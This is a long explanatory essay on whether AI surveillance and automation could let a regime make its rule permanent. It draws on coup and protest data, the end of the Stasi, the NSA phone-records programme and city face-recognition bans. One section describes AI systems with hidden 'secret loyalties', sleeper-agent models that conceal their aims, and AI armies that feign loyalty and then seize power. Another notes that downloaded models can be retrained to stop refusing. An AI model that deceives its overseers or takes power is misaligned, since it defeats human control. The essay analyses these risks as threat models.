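Finnveden and his co-authors considered much more thorough surveillance, in which an AI as capable as a person watches each citizen all the time. In 2022, renting hardware that probably matched the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost about $88,000, and watching 1.4 billion people $123 trillion, more than the world produced that year. But they point out that computing has become between six and 300 times cheaper per decade, and they expect AGI to make governments much richer. Sorting everyone's messages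 is already affordable, at a few cents per person per year.

Plotters inside the government should be easier to find than rebels among the public, because there are fewer people to search. Suppose 20 of a country's 5,000 senior officers are planning a coup, and a test classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of everyone else correctly. It would flag 19 or 20 of the plotters, along with about 50 loyal officers. Nearly three in ten of those flagged would be guilty, compared with about one in 100 if the same test were used to find 100 opponents among a million people. Hanson expects totalitarian governments to watch their own officials even more closely than the public.

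A ruler still has to trust the people who run the surveillance. In October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, Kim Jae-gyu, shot President Park Chung-hee dead at a private dinner. Surveillance also offers little protection when most of a leader's colleagues agree that the leader should go, as Khrushchev's did in 1964, because together they control the police and the files. Khrushchev's removal left the Communist Party in power, and Park's death soon led to another military government. Better surveillance of the elite might therefore keep a leader in office longer without making the regime last much longer.

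### Force without soldiers

When a crowd is too large to arrest, a government needs people willing to hurt the protesters. Surveillance can identify soldiers who have expressed doubts, and a soldier who knows his superiors read his messages may obey out of fear. But many soldiers do not know whether they will fire until they receive the order, and a whole unit may refuse together.

Automated force would remove this obstacle. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that rulers have always had to share power with the people they rely on, and that advanced AI could end this by replacing soldiers and civil servants with systems loyal to one person. In one of their scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority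 when the two conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, including ones that help the head of state seize power. Davidson et al. add that after a coup, the new ruler could use the same systems to replace even the allies who took part.

An arrest, unlike a fine, requires a body that can open a door and hold a person without killing them. Davidson and his co-authors cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. They say such robots still need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Killing is easier to automate than arresting. Drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, although Amodei noted in January that they were not yet fully autonomous.

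Partial automation could make a ruler more vulnerable to a small conspiracy. Suppose a government needs 100,000 soldiers and police to hold its cities, and loses control if a fifth of them refuse. The opposition has to win over 20,000 people. If drones do the same work with 2,000 technicians, a fifth is only 400. The government can afford to pay 2,000 people very well and watch them closely, so each is less likely to rebel. But 400 people can plan a revolt much more easily than 20,000 can, and Davidson et al. note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, each usually several hundred soldiers. The danger would disappear only if machines also repaired, charged and armed the drones, and ran the factories and power stations behind them.

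A ruler with complete automation would need less surveillance, because most people could no longer threaten the regime. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be enough for such a government to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival army or escaping into space. It could probably let people say what they liked. The ruler would also have little need to know what people think, because the regime wouldn't depend on their obedience, although ignorance of foreign threats would still be dangerous.

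### Succession, money and war

Surveillance can give a ruling party a detailed file on everyone who might become its next leader. Caplan thinks the Soviet regime could have avoided collapse if its leaders had considered only hardliners in 1985 instead of appointing Mikhail Gorbachev. But a file records what candidates have said and done, and ambitious ones have reason to hide their doubts until they are in charge. Caplan admits that perhaps nobody could have foreseen Khrushchev's turn against Stalin's legacy. On Econlib, he quotes his own suggestion that a totalitarian regime might screen people for political leanings with genetic tests, which would not depend on what they admitted. Genes have only a weak influence on political views, so such tests would misjudge many people.

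Rulers have also tried to avoid succession by living longer. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare's profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recounts that Kazakhstan's president Nursultan Nazarbayev spent millions of dollars of public money on research into longer life, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which estimated that even without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, presumably because most lose office before they grow old.

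Clare also considers a more radical possibility, in which a dictator puts an AI in charge of the army and police and instructs it to pursue the dictator's goals forever. Surveillance systems cannot do this, so it would require a separate technology. The dictator would have to trust the AI more than any human heir, and could not correct it after dying.

Succession is a smaller obstacle to lock-in than to the lasting totalitarianism that Caplan had in mind, because a regime can soften without losing power. Mao's death made China much less totalitarian, but the Communist Party has now ruled for 77 years. North Korea's ruling family has twice passed power from father to son. Caplan's cases show that harsh regimes tend to soften when a leader dies, and the Soviet Union eventually collapsed after softening. But his cases are weaker evidence that a leader's death endangers the ruling organisation.

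Economic failure usually brings down a regime indirectly, through unpaid soldiers, angry crowds or officials who lose confidence in the system. Surveillance can help a poor government aim its limited money at the people most likely to cause trouble, but it cannot produce food or fuel. AI that replaced workers could make a bigger difference, because Davidson and his co-authors think strikes and civil disobedience might then stop working against a ruler. The famines under Stalin and Mao show that a regime can survive economic disaster even without such AI if the police and army stay loyal.

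Domestic surveillance may catch spies or saboteurs, but it does almost nothing against an invading army. Defeat in war removed the Nazi government, the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and imperial Japan's military rulers, whatever control they had at home. To rule out being overthrown this way, a regime would need to be stronger than any likely combination of enemies.

### How much longer would a regime last?

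The ways past regimes ended suggest how much surveillance alone could achieve. Suppose a regime has a 3% chance of ending each year, slightly below the 3.7% average for authoritarian regimes. It would last about 33 years on average (1 divided by 0.03). In the data that Frantz and colleagues use, protest ended 10 of the 44 autocracies that fell between 2000 and 2017. If surveillance had prevented all ten and changed nothing else, the yearly chance would drop to about 2.3% and the average lifetime would rise to about 43 years. Coups ended only four of the 44, so preventing every coup as well would raise the average to about 49 years. The remaining 30 ended in other ways, such as a lost election, a civil war or an invasion.

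A regime would have even odds of lasting 1,000 years if its chance of ending each year were about 0.07%. To get that low from 3%, a ruler would have to prevent about 98% of the endings that would otherwise happen.

These figures assume that the causes are independent, but fear of protest also leads to other kinds of ending. Generals often remove a president because crowds have made the president a liability, as Sudan's army did in 2019. Governments sometimes agree to fair elections for the same reason. If half of the other 34 endings would not have happened without protest or the fear of it, perfect protection from protest would prevent 27 of the 44 endings, and the average lifetime would be about 86 years.

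| What the ruler prevents | Chance of ending each year | Average lifetime | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 33 years | 5% |
| Every ending by protest | 2.3% | 43 years | 10% |
| Every ending by protest or coup | 2.0% | 49 years | 13% |
| Every ending by protest, and half of the others | 1.2% | 86 years | 31% |
| About 43 endings in 44 | 0.07% | 1,443 years | 93% |

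Preventing protest can also make a regime more likely to end in other ways. A government that no longer fears protest may neglect the public, as Xu Xu argued, or start a reckless war. If this made other kinds of ending 29% more common, the regime would be no safer than before. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

None of the first four rows comes close to lock-in, so anyone who argues that lock-in could happen must believe that AI would change the causes of regimes ending that surveillance hardly affects. Past averages cannot rule this out, because it concerns a kind of regime that has never existed. Suppose there is a 99% chance that regimes with advanced AI will still have a 2% chance of ending each year, and a 1% chance that AI will cut this to 0.01%. The chance that such a regime lasts 1,000 years is then about 0.9%, and almost all of it comes from the unlikely case. So people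 who agree about how past regimes ended can still disagree about lock-in.

Finnveden and his co-authors add that a ruler would not need to reach such a low risk at once. A government could first secure its power for a few decades, then use that time to develop methods that would secure it for a few centuries. The hazard rate would then keep falling, as lock-in requires. But a gradual process gives opponents more time to act, because the regime would at first be entrenched but not yet locked in.

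### Rivals abroad

Other countries are the main reason to doubt that one state could lock in its rule. Caplan put the chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within 1,000 years and lasting at least 1,000 more at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, but at 25% if it falls to one. Davidson and his co-authors agree that outsiders could prevent lock-in within a single state, unless governments had signed lasting treaties not to interfere with each other.

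Even a very small risk from abroad matters over such long periods. A state that had eliminated every domestic threat, but had a 1 in 500 chance each year of falling to war or foreign intervention, would have only about a 14% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

Amodei gives reasons to think rivals might not provide this protection. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leading country could pull further ahead until others cannot catch up. Nuclear weapons might not deter it either, because its AI might find enemy submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches. It might also gain control of other countries gradually, through propaganda and surveillance, without doing anything that clearly justified a nuclear response.

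Amodei fears that even if no country pulls ahead, the world could divide into autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each bloc would be too strong for the others to conquer, and the people inside it would have no AI of their own to resist with. This seems a more plausible route to very long rule than world conquest, since it requires only that governments leave each other's populations alone, which nuclear-armed states mostly do now. Caplan expected harsh regimes to soften because their officials could compare them with freer countries, but if every bloc was autocratic, officials would have no freer country to compare with. The blocs would still compete, though, so they would have to keep adopting new technology and methods, which might weaken the rulers' control.

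Amodei considers China the greatest danger, and his main proposal is to stop selling it advanced chips and the tools to make them. His company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from this, which is a reason to look closely at his policy advice. But his argument about blocs applies to any government, and he also lists democracies and AI companies among the threats.

### Who controls the machines

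A ruler who replaces soldiers with software depends on the people who build, update and power it. Davidson and his co-authors worry about "secret loyalties", where an AI system appears to serve its owner but works for somebody else. The head of an AI company could tell the company's AI systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model could do the same to its successor. A government could then unknowingly install one of these models in its army.

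Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they have a chance to act on them. Davidson and his co-authors say the deception achieved so far is basic and easy to discover, and they think it would currently be very hard to hide a loyalty in a major AI system without colleagues noticing. They expect this to become easier once AI does most of the research. Their report is mainly a warning to democracies, but hidden loyalties would also work against a dictator. Automation could therefore make coups more likely before it makes them less likely. The risk would be especially high for the many governments that buy their AI from abroad, as Poland's ruling party did with the Pegasus spyware before reportedly losing its licence.

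Rulers could reduce this risk by using several suppliers and making their systems check one another. Finnveden and his co-authors also argue that a dominant ruler would have an easier task than today's AI developers. Without competitors, the ruler could spend decades testing each system, use slow and expensive methods, and settle for AI no smarter than people. This argument is convincing for a world government but much less so for a state with rivals, which would have to hurry. The two objections reinforce each other, because foreign competition pushes rulers to install systems before they can be sure whom those systems serve.

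The AI might also obey no one, because developers do not yet know how to guarantee that an advanced system has the goals they intended. If a ruler staged a coup with an army controlled by AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, Davidson and his co-authors expect that it might succeed at first, until the systems took power for themselves. That would end the regime without returning power to the people it had ruled.

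### Forecasts without a precedent

Caplan estimated an overall 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. Econlib (2008) quotes the passage, in which he refers to the "complexity and guesswork" behind the figure. Clare put the chance that someone will achieve permanent rule in roughly the next century at about 0.3%. He multiplied a 25% chance that AI and other technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone will then try to achieve it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed.

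An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile called the risk much lower than Caplan's 5%, mainly because few long-lasting regimes would be truly permanent. But the two estimates are closer than they look, because Caplan's covers 1,000 years, ten times as long as the profile's. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.5% per century. This similarity is weak evidence that either is right, since neither figure comes from data and Clare had read Caplan. Clare's result also depends heavily on the probabilities assumed. It would be about 1.9% if an attempt had a 30% chance of success instead of 5%, and 0.06% if the technology had a 5% chance of working.

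Some people who accept the argument acknowledge its weakness. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that this century could determine the very long-term future. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he called his own earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplied some of that detail a year later. It argues carefully that lock-in is feasible, but contains no observations of an institution that behaves as it describes.

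The paper counters that past instability is also poor evidence, because no earlier ruler had AI that could replace officials and soldiers or outlive the regime's founder. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test. Whenever a regime with advanced surveillance falls, as Hungary's government did in 2026, a defender of the claim can say that it lacked the other technologies. The separate steps of the argument are easier to test. Researchers can measure whether AI systems keep their goals as they learn, or whether auditors can find hidden loyalties.

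Finnveden and his co-authors also argue that even a small yearly chance of entering a permanently stable state adds up. At 0.1% a year, there would be a 63% chance of entering one within 1,000 years. The calculation is correct, but it depends on the disputed assumption that such states exist and that nobody can leave them. It also applies to any stable state, including a lasting democracy.

New technology could help opponents as well as rulers. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in the earlier 80,000 Hours profile, thinks AI monitoring could make regimes far more stable than those of Hitler and Stalin. He also notes that the internet and encrypted messages have given people new ways to resist, and leaves open which side will gain more. Clare expects most attempts to make a regime permanent to fail, partly because other governments and the regime's own citizens would fight them. His low estimate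 of the risk already takes this resistance into account, so the risk would be higher if people didn't resist because they assumed others would.

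## Have surveillance powers been rolled back, and what did it?

People have taken surveillance powers away from governments several times, which weakens the case for lock-in. The best-documented cases show what it took to end each power and how much of it survived, but they cannot prove that a future regime could be removed, because none of them involved AI as capable as today's. They differ greatly in scale: the dissolution of East Germany's whole secret police, the end of one American programme for collecting phone records, and bans on police face recognition in about two dozen American cities.

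### The end of the Stasi

In the summer of 1989 the Stasi knew its open opponents well. It counted 160 opposition groups with about 2,500 members in a report of June 1, reproduced by German History in Documents and Images as *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*. Its officers wrongly treated these groups as the work of foreign enemies. By late August the minister, Erich Mielke, was asking one of his generals whether another "17 June" was about to break out, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records. He meant the uprising of June 17, 1953, which Soviet tanks had crushed.

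This time the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would not use troops to save the East German government. Tens of thousands of its citizens left through Hungary after that country opened its border in September. On October 9 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the armed forces there did not attack them. A history published by the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archives, concludes that changes abroad, in society and inside the security apparatus prevented a crackdown. In December a crowd gathered at the KGB's office in Dresden, where Vladimir Putin was an officer. VOA reports that when he phoned for support, he was told that "Moscow is silent" and that nobody could act without orders.

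The Stasi kept operating for two months after the Berlin Wall fell. On November 17, 1989, the government renamed it the Office for National Security and, according to *Dissolving the Stasi*, did not at first plan to abolish it. Citizens occupied district offices in Erfurt, Leipzig and Rostock on December 4, but the Berlin headquarters kept working. On January 15, 1990, the government told the Round Table, where it negotiated with the opposition, that it had stopped monitoring post and telephones and dismissed 30,000 of the 85,000 staff. The citizens' committees overseeing the closure replied that the headquarters was still fully functional and could be used to rebuild the service. That evening, according to Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall*, several thousand people protested outside the headquarters, somebody opened the gates from within, and about 2,000 demonstrators pushed their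 way in.

Many of the staff and most of the files survived. The government planned to move 22,500 former employees into other work, including the army and police. Mielke had ordered district offices to start destroying documents on November 6, and officers tore up enough paper to fill 16,000 bags. According to the Bundesarchiv's *The Reconstruction of Torn Documents*, archivists have rebuilt 1.7 million pages by hand from 600 of the bags, and a computer program has rebuilt about 91,000 pages from 23. According to DW, West German chancellor Helmut Kohl wanted to keep the files locked away, and activists occupied the headquarters again in September 1990 to stop this. A law in force since December 29, 1991 lets people see what the Stasi recorded about them, and more than three million have done so, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi*.

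AI would probably not have saved the regime. The Stasi already had the organisers' names. Software that monitored every letter and phone call might have shown how many ordinary people agreed with them, which could have prompted earlier concessions or more arrests. But it would not have brought back Soviet support or closed Hungary's border.

AI could have made the Stasi itself much harder to dismantle. The service had offices in every district, which crowds could enter and committees could seal. A few hundred technicians could run an automated system from data centres that few people could find, and they could copy its records abroad in a day. They could also delete the originals completely, whereas archivists can still piece together torn paper files.

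### The NSA's phone records

In the United States, a leak, several official reviews, a court ruling and an expiry date in the law ended the bulk collection of phone records. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI demand records it needed for an intelligence investigation. From 2006, the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance accepted the government's argument that this let it collect phone companies' records in bulk. The NSA received the numbers, times and lengths of millions of Americans' calls, but not what the callers said.

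Edward Snowden exposed the programme in June 2013. That December, a review group appointed by President Barack Obama concluded that it "was not essential to preventing attacks", according to the Cato Institute. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, found in 2014 that the law did not authorise it, and a federal appeals court reached the same conclusion in May 2015. Section 215 was also due to expire on June 1, 2015, so the programme's supporters needed a majority in Congress to keep it. The day after it expired, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which gave the government 180 days to stop. Bulk collection ended at midnight on November 28, according to The Intercept's *Snowden effect in action* (2015).

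Under the new system, the phone companies held and searched the records. The NSA had to name a number it reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. With the court's approval, it could then get records linking that number to its contacts, and those contacts to theirs. This still reached many people. If each phone has 40 contacts, one suspect's number leads to 40 people and then to up to 1,600 more. In 2018 the agency collected 434 million records, including duplicates, on 11 targets, according to the government's annual transparency report.

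The NSA suspended the new system in early 2019. PCLOB quotes the agency's reasons, which included the programme's "relative intelligence value", its costs, and problems with compliance and data quality. *The New York Times* reported in 2020 that the programme had cost $100 million and given the FBI only two leads it did not already have. The legal authority expired in March 2020, and Congress did not renew it.

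Congress removed one surveillance method, but the government still had others. PCLOB noted that the government could still demand calling records from phone companies under other laws. Section 702 also remained in effect, and agencies kept buying data from brokers.

AI might have helped the programme survive by making it more useful. Officials could not show Congress a clear success. Software that combined call records with people's movements, purchases and messages might have produced one, and legislators would have been more reluctant to close a programme that had stopped an attack. Better software would not have changed the appeals court's ruling, which concerned what the law allowed, or the expiry date. But an automated agency might have employed fewer people like Snowden, and without a leak neither the public nor an ordinary court would have known there was anything to challenge.

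### City bans on face recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition (ACLU of Northern California, *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*). Campaigners cited research on errors, such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 finding that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph were wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The 2020 protests over George Floyd's murder brought the campaign more support. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and no new ones in 2022 or 2023.

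Police could get around some bans by asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) found that police in several Massachusetts cities believed they could still use matches supplied by other agencies. FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help* reports that San Francisco police asked outside agencies for five searches, none of which found a match, and that police in Austin, Texas, asked for at least 13. San Francisco police later admitted to six violations and blamed two officers for most of them. The campaign group Secure Justice has sued the city, alleging more violations.

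Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributes the later retreat from facial recognition bans to a surge in crime and to lobbying by the companies that make the software. Virginia dropped its ban on local police use after a year. New Orleans overturned its ban in 2022 and adopted looser rules. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that the council removed a requirement for a judge's approval after judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough. In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which allows the police to try any surveillance technology for a year without approval, according to EFF (2024).

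New Orleans police broke even the looser rules. For two years they secretly received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private network of about 5,000 cameras, some of which can recognise faces. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 after *The Washington Post* asked about them, then asked the council to relax the law, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The council declined to pass a law endorsing the network. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) cites emails in which officers were still sending the network photographs of suspects in November 2025. The department dismissed a complaint on the grounds that this was not a "use" of face recognition. Stanley infers that the practice continued into 2026, but he has no records from after November.

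Public opinion has since moved back towards limits, at least in some cities. Milwaukee's police gave up plans for face recognition in February 2026 after a public meeting, though their moratorium is voluntary and they can lift it at any time. In San Diego, most of the council voted in mid-2026 to keep Flock's plate readers. Five months later, on November 16, it voted unanimously to stop using them, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) mentions growing concern about privacy and abuse by police.

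Better AI makes bans harder to defend if their supporters based their case on the software's mistakes. In 2001 the police in Tampa, Florida, tried live face recognition in a busy neighbourhood. Stanley recalls that logs obtained by the ACLU showed the system had not identified anyone in the police database, and that interest in the technology then faded. Police can defend a system that works by pointing to arrests. The objection that officials could misuse the technology does not weaken as the software improves, and may become stronger.

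### Who could remove today's checks?

Some limits on surveillance stop the police from getting data, while others only restrict how the police use it. Limits also differ in how easily the people they restrain could abolish them.

| Check | Step it acts on | Who could remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| EU limits on biometric identification | Analysing | EU legislators, or national governments using the exceptions |
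| Limits on buying data | Collecting | The legislature that passed them |
| Short retention periods | Storing | Often a city council or the police themselves |
| End-to-end encryption | Collecting | The company that provides it, or a government that orders it to |
| Independent audit | Analysing and acting | Whoever appoints or pays the auditors |
| AI companies' usage rules | Analysing | The company, perhaps under pressure from a customer |

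Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned the police from using live face recognition, or other live biometric identification at a distance, in public places. The exceptions are for finding missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, preventing terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency the police can start first and ask within 24 hours. The Act also bans building face databases by copying pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Its rules for searching recorded footage will be looser. Barez and colleagues think its exemption for national security leaves room for governments to interpret it as they like.

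Hungary tested the EU's AI Act within weeks. In March 2025 its parliament outlawed Budapest's Pride march and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Many lawyers thought this broke EU law, but the police planned to compare photographs afterwards, so it was unclear whether the Act's ban on live identification applied. The European Commission had not stopped the plan by the day of the march in June. By most estimates more than 100,000 people came, and the police then announced they would not punish them. The size of the crowd seems to have protected the marchers more than the Act did.

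There is less evidence on limits on buying data. In 2025 Montana became the first American state to stop its agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The law does not bind federal agencies, and nobody has measured its effect. Because purchases are usually secret, it would be hard to tell whether an agency was complying.

Short retention periods limit surveillance because nobody can search a deleted record. If a city's cameras read a million plates a day, a 30-day limit leaves 30 million records to search, and New Hampshire's three-minute limit leaves about 2,000. Residents suing San Jose, California, in federal court want the police to delete plate images within 24 hours unless they get a warrant, the Miami Herald reports. But cities can change their retention rules. *Mayor’s ‘strong’ policies leave police with Flock photos longer* (Solinsky Duryea,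 2026) reports that San Francisco's police keep plate photographs longer than other cities nearby and say a 2023 ordinance prevents them from changing this, though the city's supervisors could amend it. AI creates another gap because software can write a profile of each driver before the photographs are deleted, so a retention rule has to cover whatever the software derives from the images as well as the images themselves.

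The evidence is strongest for encryption, since governments have paid tens of thousands of dollars per phone to get around it. But it doesn't protect against street cameras or plate readers, and companies can withdraw it. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British users its most secure cloud storage after the government secretly ordered it to provide access. Barez and colleagues describe a leaked proposal in which a group of senior EU officials called for access to encrypted data and rules requiring companies to retain communications records.

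Audits usually find abuses only after the damage is done. A routine audit in May 2026 found nearly 300 improper searches of San Francisco's plate database over the previous year (48 Hills, *What happened to SF’s privacy culture?*, 2026). The city tightened its rules in September but did not adopt everything its Human Rights Commission had recommended (Maxwell, *SF Adds New Flock Safeguards Following Human Rights Commission Investigation*, 2026). The fall in FBI searches of Section 702 data after 2022 is better evidence that outside scrutiny can change behaviour. But auditors need independence, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members of PCLOB, leaving it with too few to issue new reports. Privacy International found that the British government exempts intelligence agencies from many rules that would otherwise cover their use of AI.

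Barez and colleagues propose audit logs that do not depend on trusting the agency. Each time a system analysed somebody's data, it would add a mathematical proof to the log, which outsiders could check without seeing the data. They acknowledge that current methods for this are fragile. The log would also miss any searches that an agency ran outside the official system.

### Models that anyone can download

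AI companies' usage rules can work when customers send their data to the company's own computers, because the company can then look for forbidden uses and close accounts. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to fix the code of a tool for monitoring protests and political posts on Western platforms, and whose users claimed to be supplying Chinese security services. But OpenAI found that the tool itself appeared to run on a version of Llama, a Meta model that people can download.

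A downloaded model runs on the user's own machines, so its developer cannot see what the user does with it, switch it off or take it back. The licence may forbid surveillance, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover a breach and persuade a court to act, which is hopeless against a foreign police ministry. Users can also retrain the model on a few hundred examples so that it stops refusing requests.

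Governments usually can't download the strongest models, but they don't need them to sort short messages. The imagined country of 50 million people would have to process about 100 billion tokens a day. If one server chip can process 5,000 tokens a second with a small model, the government would need about 230 chips, which even a poor country could probably buy or rent. Company rules may still slow down work that needs the best models, such as long investigations or analyzing large amounts of video, but only until downloadable models catch up. A government can also pressure a company that keeps its rules, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

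### Bostrom's case for more surveillance

Some people argue that the world could be more dangerous without strong surveillance than with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known version of this argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most technologies so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one could be a black ball that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use one, and no police force today could find them all in time.

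Bostrom concludes that if such a technology appears, civilisation will probably be devastated unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everybody opposes, and no institution can make countries solve their shared problems. He suggests that extremely effective preventive policing would be one way out. He imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI checks the recordings and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

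Bostrom does not recommend building this system now, and he warns that merely preparing one creates a risk that somebody will use it for totalitarian ends. The strength of his conditional claim depends on how likely a black ball is, which nobody knows. AI makes the question more pressing because it could help people design weapons such as viruses and make the monitoring affordable.

The policing would have to be nearly perfect to work. If one person in a million would use a home-made bomb, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and a system that stopped 99.9% of them would miss eight. The system would also have to cover every country, with no way to opt out or switch it off. A regime trying to make its power permanent would want the same features. Where a weapon needs an unusual ingredient, governments can control the ingredient instead of monitoring everyone. Companies that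 make DNA to order, for example, can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous virus. Such controls would not help if the materials were as common as in Bostrom's example.

### Searching without seeing everyone's data

Other proposals aim to keep surveillance's benefits while revealing little about innocent people. A dog that sniffs luggage for explosives already does this, because the handler learns only whether the dog reacted. Cryptography can do something similar with records. In 2010 the FBI was hunting two bank robbers, and phone companies gave it more than 150,000 numbers that had connected to towers near several of the robberies. Agents looked for numbers that appeared near more than one. Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum showed in 2014 how investigators could run such a search without seeing the other numbers.

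In this method several bodies, such as the police, a court and a watchdog, each use their own secret key to scramble every number on every list. The order in which they do this doesn't affect the result, so the same phone number always ends up as the same code. The bodies then compare the codes and together unscramble only those that appear on enough lists. If three towers each recorded 50,000 phones and only one phone was at all three, the police would learn that phone's number and the length of each list.

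Differential privacy instead protects statistics by adding random noise to published totals, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. A transport ministry could use it to count commuters without tracking anyone. Barez and colleagues argue that it would make keeping records on whole populations less rewarding, although more noise also makes the results less accurate. It would not help police find a particular suspect, so they would have little reason to adopt it for that.

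The main difficulty with a limited search is that its limits can be changed later. In August 2021 Apple announced software that would compare photographs being uploaded to its cloud storage with a list of codes for known images of child sexual abuse. Apple would learn nothing about an account until about 30 of its photographs matched. Security researchers objected that a government could demand that Apple add other pictures to the list, such as protest posters, and the software would find those just as well. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

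The same objection applies to any search that reveals only the guilty, because somebody has to define guilt. Software that exposed only dissidents would help a dictator, since it would avoid many of the false accusations that turn harmless people into enemies. Dividing the keys protects people only if a court or watchdog that holds one can refuse to use it.
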